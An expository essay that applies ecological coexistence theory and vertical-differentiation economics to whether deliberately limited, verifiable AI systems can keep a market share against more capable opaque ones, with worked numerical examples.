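# Can deliberately limited, verifiable AI systems survive competition from more capable opaque ones?

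## What verifiable and opaque AI systems are, and why competition is thought to matter

A verifiable AI system is one whose workings or outputs an outsider can check against a stated standard. People can test an opaque system's outputs, but nobody can reliably read its internal reasons. Deep neural networks, the technology behind most well-known AI of the past decade, are opaque because they compute their answers from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, none of which corresponds to a rule that a person wrote. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes users, regulators and even designers as having difficulty understanding these internal reasons.

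Secrecy can also make a system opaque. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts used in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone would be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it.

Making an AI system verifiable usually means giving up some capability. Developers often deliberately limit such a system's scope, autonomy or flexibility so that people can check it. Buyers who care only about results may then prefer an opaque rival. If enough of them do, verifiable systems will exist only in research papers, and nobody will benefit from any safety they offer. Writers on AI safety have debated since the early 2010s whether this outcome is likely.

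### Four ways of being verifiable

A system can have a structure that people can read, like the points cards doctors use to estimate a patient's risk. Rudin reproduced a five-line card for criminal justice that a machine-learning program had built from data. Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance violation, gets one point for age and one for the arrests. A score of 2 corresponds to a 73.1% chance of another arrest within three years. Anyone can redo the sum or object to a line. To stay readable, however, the model has to be small, so it cannot use a pattern that only shows up across hundreds of interacting variables. Finding a good small model is also harder than fitting a big one.

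Formal verification gives a different kind of assurance, a proof that the system meets a specification. Engineers might prove that a lift's control program never opens the doors while the car is moving, and have a computer check every step. The program must be simple enough to reason about, which limits its flexibility, and somebody has to write the requirement down exactly. The proof covers only what the specification includes, so this one would not show that the lift ever arrives.

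Restricting a system's scope or agency limits it from the outside. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea of "tool" AI in 2011, used Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as differing by one instruction. Both calculate which action would score highest, but a tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. The user of a tool gives up having the software act for them, so a driver using Google Maps still has to drive the car.

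Finally, some outputs can be checked without trusting their maker, so the system that produces them can be entirely opaque. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to verify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in 2014 that certain mathematical problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Relying on such checks limits the range of questions, because nobody can check a medical prognosis or a business strategy that way on the day they receive it.

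Sellers of opaque systems offer post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards. Rudin objected that such an explanation cannot be fully faithful, because one that matched the original model everywhere would itself be a readable model and could replace it. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user does not know which. It can also match the model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS did not depend on race, beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that training can produce many equally accurate models with different internal workings,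 so even a perfect explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set.

Computational reliabilism holds that a person is justified in accepting a system's output if the system is demonstrably reliable, even without knowing the reasons for it. Buyers who take that view have little reason to pay for readability. Hatherley replies that reliability is hard to establish in the cases that matter, because a diagnostic system may outperform doctors across the whole population but do worse than them on one group of patients, with no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other.

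### The safety tax

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the general name for what is given up to make a system safer. EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, an entry in an online reference work, describes it as the extra cost of making an AI aligned (reliably doing what people intend) rather than leaving it unaligned. This can be money, delay or lost capability. The tax can range from zero, in which case everyone might as well build the safe version, to prohibitive, in which case LessWrong's *Alignment tax* (2022) calls alignment "functionally impossible".

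In his 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get actors to accept it, by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate so that nobody loses by going first. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by modifying the algorithms that developers use anyway.

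Both responses also apply to verifiability. A law requiring every lender to give reasons places the burden of verifiability on all of them, and a better method for finding small, accurate models reduces that burden. The debate over whether verifiable systems can survive is largely about how big the burden is and whether it grows.

### The case for exclusion

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that restricting an AI's agency puts it at a large and growing disadvantage. The essay has two parts, one about economics and one about intelligence, and its examples date mostly from 2015 to 2022.

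The economic part rests on Amdahl's law. If one step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the firm's trading speed, while a competitor that removes the supervisor has no such limit. The disadvantage of keeping a supervisor therefore grows as the AI improves. Branwen added that supervisors lose their skill, like drivers who follow GPS directions, until they cause more errors than they correct.

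The argument about intelligence starts from the point that an agent can always refrain from acting and so behave like a tool. The best agent should therefore do at least as well as the best tool, given enough data to learn when action is useless. Branwen argued that it will usually do better, because a system that chooses what to look at learns faster. On one toy problem, a learner that picks its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) of them to reduce its error to ε, while a passive learner needs about 1/ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman after playing against itself.

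These two parts do not have equal force against a verifiable product. AlphaGo explored during training, on a Go board, so its success is a reason to let a system act while it learns, but it doesn't show how much freedom the finished system needs. The bottleneck argument does apply to the finished system, at least where speed decides who wins. Branwen allowed that regulation or fear of disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there." *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying a more recent book on AI risk, similarly argues that laboratories are now making their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

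In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued more broadly that natural selection operates on anything that meets three conditions: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many of them, derive new ones from old ones and copy whatever sells. "Fitness" here means only how widely a system spreads. By this standard, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls an AI "selfish" if it helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, without implying that the AI has intentions.

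Hendrycks appealed to the Price equation, a general formula for change under selection. In its standard form it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Let *z* be how readable a system is, *w* how widely it spreads, and a bar the average over all systems. If less readable systems spread more, the covariance of *z* and *w* is negative and pulls average readability down. The last term, the change between a system and its successors, can offset this if developers keep finding ways to make the next version more readable. This corresponds to Christiano's "reduce the tax." Even if average readability falls, the equation alone does not rule out a stable minority of readable systems, which could shrink to a twentieth of the market and stay there permanently.

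Hendrycks cited the history of the field as evidence that selection was already at work. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, had explicit rules, separable components and a firm mathematical basis. Developers later moved from rules to hand-made features, then to features the machine learned, trading some transparency for performance at each step. This history fairly describes the systems at the front of research, but it is weaker evidence about what hospitals or lenders bought.

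His web browser example is more worrying for anyone counting on a protected market. Microsoft's monopoly protected Internet Explorer, which some websites required and users could not remove. Users still left as it fell behind, and Microsoft released the last version in 2022.

### The case for survival

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that competition would not favour all-purpose agents. Customers pay for services, such as translating a text, driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every skill. Meeting demand for new services requires the ability to develop them, but developers can automate AI development piece by piece. He concluded that a large collection of bounded systems, which he called comprehensive AI services, could do everything a self-modifying general agent could, and that such an agent would offer "no compelling value".

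Drexler also disputed that limits reduce performance. He argued that optimising a component more strongly for a bounded task constrains it more tightly, because an optimised component wastes no effort on anything else. Dividing the work among components lets developers test each one separately, restrict the information it receives and set independent systems to check one another. He defended verifiability through restricted scope, which allows the inside of a component to remain a black box, so his argument does not particularly support the case for readable models.

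He conceded that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and he expected somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevented it, since the same services would make them easier to build. He also wrote before large language models became widespread. One such model can translate, write programs and hold a conversation, which undercuts his expectation that broad ability would come from assembling specialised parts. His argument that holds up best is the distinction between how developers produce a system and what they let it do afterwards, which is also where Branwen's argument about intelligence is weakest.

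Rudin went further than Drexler, arguing that for many problems a model with a readable structure gives up almost no accuracy. In 2018 she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She compared COMPAS, which predicts reoffending from more than 130 inputs, with a list of three rules. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. The length of the COMPAS survey also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain an error.

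The program that found the three rules minimises the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ at 0.01, it keeps a rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin's experience with New York's electricity grid suggested that readability can also raise accuracy. On a fixed dataset the competing methods differed by at most 1%, but engineers who could read the models spotted faults in the data, and correcting those faults brought larger gains.

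Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains when and why simple models can perform as well as complex ones. When outcomes are noisy, as with crime or equipment failure, a complicated model mostly fits the noise, so analysts have to use simpler ones. Many different models then perform about equally well (the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts), and with so many good models, some are likely to be simple. Images and language have little noise, since a picture of a chair, for example, always contains a chair, and Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate there.

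Results are mixed even for data in tables. Johansson and colleagues compared methods on 16 classification tasks from drug research and found that opaque combinations of models were more accurate, though choosing a readable model lowered accuracy only to a limited extent. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews their work alongside a public policy study that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability. Hybrid systems send some cases to a readable model and the rest to an opaque one. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026), the accuracy of hybrid systems typically drops as the readable model handles more cases.

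The COMPAS comparison is also discouraging for Rudin's side, because courts kept moving towards proprietary scores even though the three rules were free and about as accurate. Rudin argued that this happened because nobody can charge much for three rules. She thought only policy could change this, such as a ban on black boxes in high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

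### What the dispute turns on

How much worse does the verifiable system do on the measure that buyers use, and is this performance gap growing? The gap can widen with every improvement in AI in some markets, as Branwen's bottleneck implies, and stay near zero in others however large the networks get, as Rudin's noisy problems imply.

A gap in capability between verifiable and opaque systems matters less if they have different buyers. A court that must justify its decisions and a trading firm that must act in microseconds are unlikely to want the same system. Ecologists use the term niche overlap for how much species depend on the same resources, and they weigh it against the difference in competitive strength to work out whether a weaker species can persist.

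Buyers might pay for verifiability, either by choice or because a regulator requires it, or a charity or the state might fund it. The case of COMPAS suggests that an accurate product can lose to competitors if nobody pays for it.

Opaque rivals can enter the niche immediately where the standard is an easy check on the output, since an opaque solver can pass it as well as any other. Where a law requires only an explanation, a vendor may be able to attach a post-hoc one and sell the same black box as before.

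## Coexistence theory and the conditions for a weaker competitor to survive

Ecologists have spent a century working out when a weaker competitor dies out and when it survives in small numbers beside a stronger one. Vito Volterra, Alfred Lotka and Georgy Gause wrote the basic equations between the mid-1920s and the mid-1930s, and since the 1980s researchers have also used them to describe new technologies displacing old ones. For verifiable AI, the equations give the largest performance gap at which a product can survive, depending on how much its buyers overlap with the opaque rival's.

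### Competitive exclusion

Suppose two species eat the same food and nothing else limits them. In Volterra and Lotka's equations, both grow more slowly as their total consumption rises, and each stops growing at some level of total consumption. If one species can still grow at a level where the other shrinks, it keeps growing and the other dies out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. The size of the advantage affects only how long it takes. The two could coexist if their limits were exactly equal, but Mustafin and Kantarbayeva call that case highly unlikely in *Resource competition and technological diversity* (2021).

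The simplest pessimistic view of verifiable AI is that even a small permanent disadvantage eliminates a verifiable system if an opaque one sells to exactly the same buyers for exactly the same purpose.

### The equations and the invasion test

Gause's version also covers competitors that get in each other's way only partly:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁)/K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, or the numbers of customers of two products, and t is time. The growth rate r is how fast each one grows when it is rare and has no rival. The carrying capacity K is the size each would reach alone. The competition coefficient a₁₂ measures how much one member of population 2 holds back population 1, compared with one more member of population 1. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two customers of product 2 take up as much room in product 1's market as one customer of product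 1. The coefficient a₂₁ measures the effect of population 1 on population 2.

To find out whether product 2 can survive, let product 1 have the market to itself, so that N₁ = K₁, and then introduce a handful of customers for product 2. With N₂ close to zero, the second equation gives a growth rate per customer of

r₂(1 − a₂₁K₁/K₂).

This is positive if a₂₁ is less than K₂/K₁. Likewise, product 1 can recover from rarity if a₁₂ is less than K₁/K₂. This is the invasion test. If both products pass, neither can disappear, because each starts growing again whenever it becomes rare. If only one passes, it takes the whole market. If neither passes, the one with the better start wins. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect only how fast this happens, so a product can't secure its survival by spreading quickly.

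When both pass, they settle at

N₁ = (K₁ − a₁₂K₂)/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁) and N₂ = (K₂ − a₂₁K₁)/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁).

### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

The ecologist Peter Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* (2011), combined the two tests into one condition with two quantities. The first is niche overlap, ρ, which runs from 0 (the competitors share nothing) to 1 (they share everything). The second is the fitness ratio, κ₁/κ₂, which is the overall competitive strength of one divided by that of the other. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, give formulas for both. In Gause's notation they become:

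ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁) and κ₁/κ₂ = (K₁/K₂)√(a₂₁/a₁₂).

Passing both invasion tests means that K₁/K₂ lies between a₁₂ and 1/a₂₁. Multiplying all three terms by √(a₂₁/a₁₂) gives Chesson's condition:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

The less two competitors overlap, the larger the fitness advantage the stronger one needs to exclude the weaker one. If the overlap is 2/3, for example, the stronger competitor must be more than one and a half times as fit.

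In the model Chesson used, a species' fitness is the most food it could gather minus the food it needs to maintain itself, with the difference divided by how strongly it reacts to scarcity. A rough equivalent for a product is the most revenue it could earn minus the cost of staying in business, divided by how sharply it shrinks when customers become scarce. A product's accuracy affects its fitness only by changing these quantities.

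A weaker competitor can therefore gain from equalising or stabilising mechanisms. Equalising mechanisms bring the fitness ratio closer to 1. Examples include better methods for finding small, accurate models and anything that burdens the stronger competitor. Chesson gives the example of a predator that feeds on the dominant species, so that the dominant species needs more food to replace its losses. A compulsory audit of opaque systems would have a similar effect on their vendors. Stabilising mechanisms reduce the overlap, so that each competitor is limited mainly by its own kind.

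Chesson, in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), calls stabilising mechanisms essential, so equalising mechanisms cannot replace them. If ρ is 1, meaning that the competitors' niches overlap completely, coexistence would require a fitness ratio both greater and less than 1, which is impossible. Even if the competitors are equal, their numbers drift, and nothing brings back one that has become rare by chance. This may help explain why Rudin's three rules did not displace COMPAS, since matching a rival's accuracy gives buyers no particular reason to switch.

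*Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) reviews field measurements of fitness ratios and niche overlap. Among long-lived plants in five North American grasslands, the average fitness ratio was 1.5 and the average overlap was 0.29, so the weaker species were well within the limit for coexistence. Studies of annual plants in California, however, found that most pairs should be unable to coexist. Barabás and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the researchers measured competition at a single time and place, and so missed differences that only appear across wet and dry years or different patches of ground. A comparison of AI systems on one benchmark has the same weakness, because it shows which system is better at one task under one set of conditions but reveals little about how far their buyers overlap.

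### A worked example

Suppose an opaque system has K = 100 (in thousands of customers, say) and a verifiable one has K = 70, with the same competition coefficient a in both directions. The square roots then simplify, so ρ equals a and the fitness ratio is K₁/K₂.

| K, opaque | K, verifiable | a | Fitness ratio | Limit (1/ρ) | Opaque customers | Verifiable customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
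| 100 | 70 | 0.6 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 91 | 16 |
| 120 | 70 | 0.6 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 120 | 0 |
| 120 | 84 | 0.6 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 109 | 19 |
| 120 | 70 | 0.3 | 1.71 | 3.33 | 109 | 37 |

In the first row, the opaque system's 100 customers take up 0.6 × 100 = 60 of the 70 places in the verifiable system's market. That leaves room for 10, so the verifiable system can grow from a very small number of customers. The opaque system settles at about 91 customers and the verifiable system at about 16. Without competition, the verifiable system would have 70% as many customers as the opaque one, but with competition it gets only about 15% of all customers.

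The opaque system then improves until it could hold 120 customers alone. It now takes up the equivalent of 72 places, more than the verifiable system's 70, so the verifiable system dies out even though it has not become any worse.

The last two rows show the two ways the verifiable system can survive. If it improves by the same 20%, to 84, the fitness ratio returns to 1.43 and it keeps about 19 customers. If it stays at 70 but a falls to 0.3, because it now sells mostly to buyers who have little use for the opaque system, it keeps about 37. In this example, the verifiable system gains more customers by halving the overlap than by matching its rival's improvement.

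### When the gap moves

AI systems keep changing, so the fitness ratio will too. If it starts at R and grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches the limit after

t = ln(1/(ρR))/ln(1 + g) years.

If the ratio starts at 100/70 and grows 10% a year, it passes the limit after about 1.6 years with an overlap of 0.6, about 9 years with an overlap of 0.3, and about 20 years with an overlap of 0.1. Reducing the overlap once therefore only postpones exclusion. To survive indefinitely at that growth rate, the verifiable system would have to reduce its overlap by about 9% every year.

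If the ratio stays constant, coexistence lasts however much both systems improve. The bottleneck Branwen describes would make the ratio grow, while the noisy problems Rudin describes would keep it near 1. Researchers have also reported a roughly constant gap for one kind of readable language model. The fitness ratio need not follow capability, because K counts customers. For example, a translation program that becomes ten times better than its users need will not gain ten times as many users.

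In *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, Terry (2024) tested the theory on a competitive gap that changed over time, using a cool-adapted and a heat-tolerant species of fruit fly from the Australian rainforest. Terry kept the cool-adapted flies in small vials, added some of the heat-tolerant ones, and raised the temperature by 0.4°C in each 12-day generation. Under Chesson's condition, the heat-tolerant species should have begun to exclude the other at about generation 8. The cool-adapted flies died out at generation 6 on average, with wide variation between vials.

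The forecast was roughly right but too optimistic. The populations typically had only about 20 females, so bad luck could wipe them out before average conditions made survival impossible, and no flies could arrive from outside to restart a lost population. A niche product with 20 customers is in a similar position. The parallel is imperfect in one respect, because heat harmed the weaker species directly as well as helping its rival. Even with no competitor, the flies lasted only to about generation 7.5 under the same steady warming.

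### Technologies competing for resources

Gause's equations leave out the resources that competitors compete for. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva built a model that includes them. In it, each technology is a population of similar firms that all need the same set of resources, which arrive from outside at a steady rate. The firms produce as much as their scarcest resource allows, new firms appear in proportion to output, and existing firms close at a constant rate.

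With a single resource, the outcome depends on each technology's break-even level, the amount of the resource per firm at which new firms exactly replace those that close:

S* = K/(γ/D − 1).

Here γ is the fastest rate at which the population of firms can grow, D is the rate at which firms close, and K is now the amount of the resource at which a firm takes it up at half its maximum speed. The technology with the lowest S* wins because its firms keep multiplying until too little of the resource is left for firms using any other technology to break even. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva simulated five technologies with invented figures. The technology with the lowest S*, 0.75, displaced the other four, and the next lowest S* was about 1.07.

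In a steady state, the number of surviving technologies cannot exceed the number of limiting resources, meaning those whose scarcity stops some developer from growing. Each survivor must also be limited by a different resource. Suppose every AI developer needs computer chips and engineers who can write exact specifications. Opaque and verifiable systems could coexist if the makers of opaque systems ran out of chips first and the makers of verifiable ones ran out of engineers first. If chips limited both, only the more efficient user of chips would last.

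Buyers can be a limiting resource too. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva treat the spending power of potential customers this way when they fit their model to iPod sales. Groups of buyers don't quite fit the case of several resources, though, because a firm needs all of its inputs but can survive on one group of customers. In *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024) derive the same limit, that at most M species can stably coexist on M resources, for models that include substitutable resources like these.

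A market may not reach the ceiling. Hospitals and advertisers may be separate groups of buyers, but one opaque system can win both if it is the better product for each. A verifiable system can last only if some group prefers it at the prices and quality on offer. In research on resource partitioning, sociologists have studied how small specialist firms find such groups.

The ceiling also applies only to steady conditions. Barabás and colleagues describe how species can share one resource if they do well at different times and can store the gains from good years, as desert plants do with dormant seeds. Demand for verifiable AI might similarly rise after a conspicuous failure of an opaque system and fade afterwards. Long contracts signed while demand was high would then sustain suppliers after it fell, as dormant seeds sustain the plants through bad years.

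### Refuges and complements

A population can also persist where it would otherwise lose the competition if newcomers keep arriving from somewhere safer. Cui and colleagues represent this with a term for migration from other places in their general equation for a local population. For a product, the safer place could be a government programme or a charity that keeps supplying users, money or staff whatever happens in the open market.

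In the second row of the worked example's table, the verifiable system dies out. If it has a growth rate r of 1 a year and gains one extra unit of customers a year from outside, it settles at about 9 instead. If the opaque system keeps improving until its K is 200, the same support keeps the verifiable system at only about 1.4. A refuge can therefore preserve a technology against any gap, but at a size that shrinks as the gap grows. The technology still fails the invasion test, and it disappears if the support ends. Chesson's fitness measure assumes a closed population, so it cannot by itself distinguish a product that can survive without support from one that depends on a refuge.

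Some verifiable systems don't compete with opaque ones. A program that checks an opaque system's output complements that system, because people need more checking as they use the system more. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva list such relationships separately from competition, as cooperation when both sides gain and as commensalism when one side gains and the other is unaffected.

In Gause's equations, a complement has a negative competition coefficient. Suppose that a checking program would have 70 customers on its own, that a₂₁ is −0.2, and that a₁₂ is 0 because the checker has no effect on the opaque system. An opaque system with 120 customers then raises the checker's total to 70 + 0.2 × 120 = 94, and one with 240 customers raises it to 118. Chesson's condition no longer applies, because the fitness ratio requires dividing by zero when a₁₂ is zero, and the overlap is the square root of a negative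 number when a₁₂ is positive. The performance gap no longer threatens the checker, which gains customers when the opaque system improves. The checker can still lose customers if somebody offers a better one or if buyers decide they can do without checking.

### Objections to the theory

The worked example changed the overlap and left everything else alone. Song and colleagues object that this is almost never possible, because the same traits determine both overlap and fitness. They place each species at a position μ on a line of resources, with the most plentiful resources at zero. Each species uses resources within a width σ of its position, and the supply is spread over a width ω. In that case:

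ρ = exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/4σ²) and κ₁/κ₂ = exp((μ₂² − μ₁²)/2(σ² + ω²)).

Both formulas contain the positions and σ, so a species that moves away from its rival changes its fitness as well as the overlap. For AI, the line could run from typical buyers at zero to buyers who care increasingly about checking. Put the opaque system at 0 and the verifiable one at 2, with σ = 1. The overlap is then 0.37, which allows coexistence up to a fitness ratio of 2.7. If demand is broad (ω = 2), the ratio is 1.5 and the verifiable system survives. If demand is narrow (ω = 0.5), the ratio is 5 and the verifiable system dies out, because hardly any buyers care that much about checking.

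Small differences are especially unhelpful. When two competitors are nearly identical, halving the difference between them cuts the reduction in overlap to a quarter but only halves the change in fitness, unless the rival is exactly at zero. A slightly more readable product may therefore lose more in fitness than it gains in distinctness. Song and colleagues conclude that overlap and fitness summarise the results of competition and should not be treated as its causes.

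This is a serious objection to the last row of the table. A vendor that withdraws to courts and hospitals to reduce its overlap will probably also reduce K, the number of customers it could have alone. With the opaque system's K at 120 and a at 0.3, the verifiable system survives as long as its own K stays above 36. It could therefore lose almost half of its potential market of 70 and still survive, whereas before withdrawing it was heading for extinction.

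Species adapt as firms do, only more slowly, which answers the objection that firms change their strategies and species do not. In 2021 Pastore and Barabás modelled two competitors whose traits evolve while they compete. In environments with a broad range of resources, the species' traits tended to diverge and the two coexisted. In narrow environments, they tended to converge on the best position, and one often died out. Pastore and Barabás concluded that evolution often destroys coexistence.

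Firms can also copy each other, which species generally cannot. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva note that firms pass on what they have learned, which makes technological change much faster than genetic change. If an opaque vendor wins over a readable model's buyers by adding a post-hoc explanation, the overlap rises within a single product cycle. The coefficients in the equations are therefore best read as describing a market at one point in time.

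Increasing returns are a more serious problem for the theory. Gause's equations assume that a product wins each new customer more easily when it has few of them. Many technologies instead win customers more easily as they gain more of them, for example because users supply data that improves the product or because revenue pays for the next version. A similar problem in biology is the Allee effect, in which a population below a certain size shrinks because its members are too few to find mates or defend themselves.

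Barabás and colleagues show that the invasion test can then be wrong in both directions. In one of their examples, neither of two species can grow from small numbers, so both fail the test, yet they coexist permanently if both start out numerous enough. In another, a newcomer invades, drives out the resident, and then dies out because it can't maintain the population alone. In Gause's equations, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect if at least one product passes the test. With increasing returns, however, a few years of support could help a verifiable system grow large enough to sustain itself, although a system that had been doing well could also be eliminated by a few bad years.

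The theory also deals mainly with pairs of competitors, whereas most AI markets have several opaque vendors. Barabás and colleagues describe three species that coexist even though one fails the invasion test, because the other two cannot coexist without it. Song and colleagues doubt that Chesson's condition has any simple equivalent for larger groups.

The condition for two competitors with diminishing returns still holds, and Song and colleagues accept it as correct. The more general conclusions also hold up reasonably well. A weaker product needs buyers, or some other limiting resource, that its rival cannot easily take, and matching the rival's performance does not replace them. If the fitness ratio keeps growing, it will eventually become too large for coexistence at any fixed amount of overlap. The figures in the worked example are illustrative. To estimate *a* for real products, somebody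 would have to record how many customers the verifiable vendor loses each time its opaque rival improves.

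## Why some buyers keep choosing the weaker product

People buy economy seats and cheap wine although they know better ones are on sale. Economists call products vertically differentiated when everyone would choose the same one if the prices were equal. The weaker product survives because some buyers will not pay much for the improvement. Verifiable AI could also attract buyers for a reason other than price, since some may accept worse performance in order to check a system's work.

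### When everyone agrees which product is better

In the early 1980s, the economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton worked out when two firms can both make money in such a market. In a simple version of their model, one firm sells a product of quality s₁ and the other a better product of quality s₂. Each costs c to make. Every buyer buys one of the two and will pay up to θ more for each extra unit of quality. The value of θ varies across buyers, spread evenly from θ_L to θ_H, where θ_H − θ_L = 1.

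A buyer takes the better product if the extra quality is worth more to them than the difference in price, that is, if θ(s₂ − s₁) > p₂ − p₁. When each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, the prices are

p₁ = c + (θ_H − 2θ_L)(s₂ − s₁)/3

p₂ = c + (2θ_H − θ_L)(s₂ − s₁)/3

and the weaker firm's share of buyers is (θ_H − 2θ_L)/3. It sells something only if the keenest buyer values quality more than twice as much as the least keen.

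If tastes run from 0.5 to 1.5, the weaker firm gets one sixth of the buyers. The better firm could win them too, but it would have to cut its price for everyone, including the many who are willing to pay more. If tastes run from 1 to 2, the weaker firm gets nobody, even if it sells at cost, because even the least keen buyer will pay the better firm's full markup.

The weaker product's market share does not depend on the performance gap, s₂ − s₁. As the gap widens, the two firms compete less on price and both markups grow in proportion to it, so the weaker firm earns more when it is further behind. These results hold only while everyone buys one product or the other. With tastes from 0.5 to 1.5 and no production costs, they stop holding once the better product has more than four times the quality of the weaker one.

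A weaker product that costs d less to make gains an extra d/(3(s₂ − s₁)) of the buyers. Verifiable systems are often more expensive to build, which makes d negative. If tastes range from 0.5 to 1.5, the weaker firm loses its entire one-sixth share when its product costs half the gap, (s₂ − s₁)/2, more to make.

### Adding verifiability

Now suppose that the weaker product is verifiable and that buyers differ in how much they would pay to be able to check it. For each buyer, take the value of the opaque product's extra performance and subtract the value of checking. What remains is the opaque product's net advantage for that buyer. If the net advantage runs evenly from a to b, the same calculation gives the verifiable product a share of

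(b − 2a)/(3(b − a)).

The table starts from the market in which the weaker firm sold nothing. The value of checking changes at a constant rate from the buyer who cares least about performance to the one who cares most.

| Value of extra performance | Value of checking, least keen buyer | Value of checking, keenest buyer | Net advantage of opaque product | Verifiable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 2 | 0% |
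| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 33% |
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 to 2 | 40% |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 for everyone | 0% |
| 3 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 to 6 | 17% |

In the second row, verifiability attracts a third of the market even though no buyer values it more than performance. In the third row, some buyers do value it more and would choose the verifiable product at equal prices. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, calls this horizontal differentiation, meaning that some people prefer one product and others prefer another at the same price.

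In the fourth row, the buyers who most want checking also most want performance, as a hospital might. The two preferences cancel out, so the opaque product has the same net advantage for every buyer and the verifiable one sells nothing. A vendor therefore learns little from average demand for verifiability. It needs buyers who want to check a system and have little use for the opaque product's extra performance, which is close to what low niche overlap means in Chesson's condition.

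In the last row, the performance gap triples while the value buyers place on checking stays the same, and the verifiable system's share falls by half. A fixed preference for checking protects the verifiable system less as the gap grows.

### Why research spending concentrates a market

When tastes range from 0.5 to 1.5, the better firm has five times as many customers as the weaker one and five times the markup, so it makes 25 times the profit. This difference matters a great deal if firms must spend money to improve quality.

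Sutton later studied sunk costs, which a firm pays before it sells anything and cannot recover by leaving the market. Technology sets some of these costs, such as the cost of a basic factory. In a standard model of identical competing producers, each of n firms earns S/n² before sunk costs, where S is total annual sales. If S is $1 billion and each firm has sunk costs of $40 million a year, five firms can break even. If S grows to $100 billion, 50 can.

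Other sunk costs, such as research and advertising, are endogenous, meaning that firms choose them to win customers. A larger market makes any given improvement more valuable, so firms spend more on it, and rivals have to match them or fall behind. If keeping up takes 4% of total sales, five firms can break even whether those sales are $1 billion or $100 billion. The extra sales go into research instead of supporting more firms.

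Frontier AI models fit this description fairly well, since a developer pays for training once, however many people use the result. In a review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantive providers of closed models, which are models whose parameters the developer keeps private. A vendor of verifiable systems that sold to only one sixth of the buyers could not finance the same research. It is safest where better performance no longer attracts its customers, because a rival then cannot win them by spending more.

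### Quality that buyers cannot see

Buyers in these models know what they are getting. George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market shows what can happen when they don't. Suppose half the systems on sale are carefully checked, cost 80 to supply and are worth 100 to a buyer. The other half only look carefully checked, cost 40 to supply and are worth 50. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 75, the average value. Suppliers of the good systems lose money at that price and leave. Once buyers notice that the good systems are gone, the price drops to 50, although every buyer would have paid 80 for a system they knew was good.

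Something similar can happen with hosted AI models. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied companies that sell hosted access to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Hosts offering a model under the same name differed in speed, how much text they accepted and how they reported errors. A host may also compress or modify the model, and customers can't tell from the name alone whether it has.

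Public test scores can also understate the gap between models. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about 4–6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months behind on those with private questions. One plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data.

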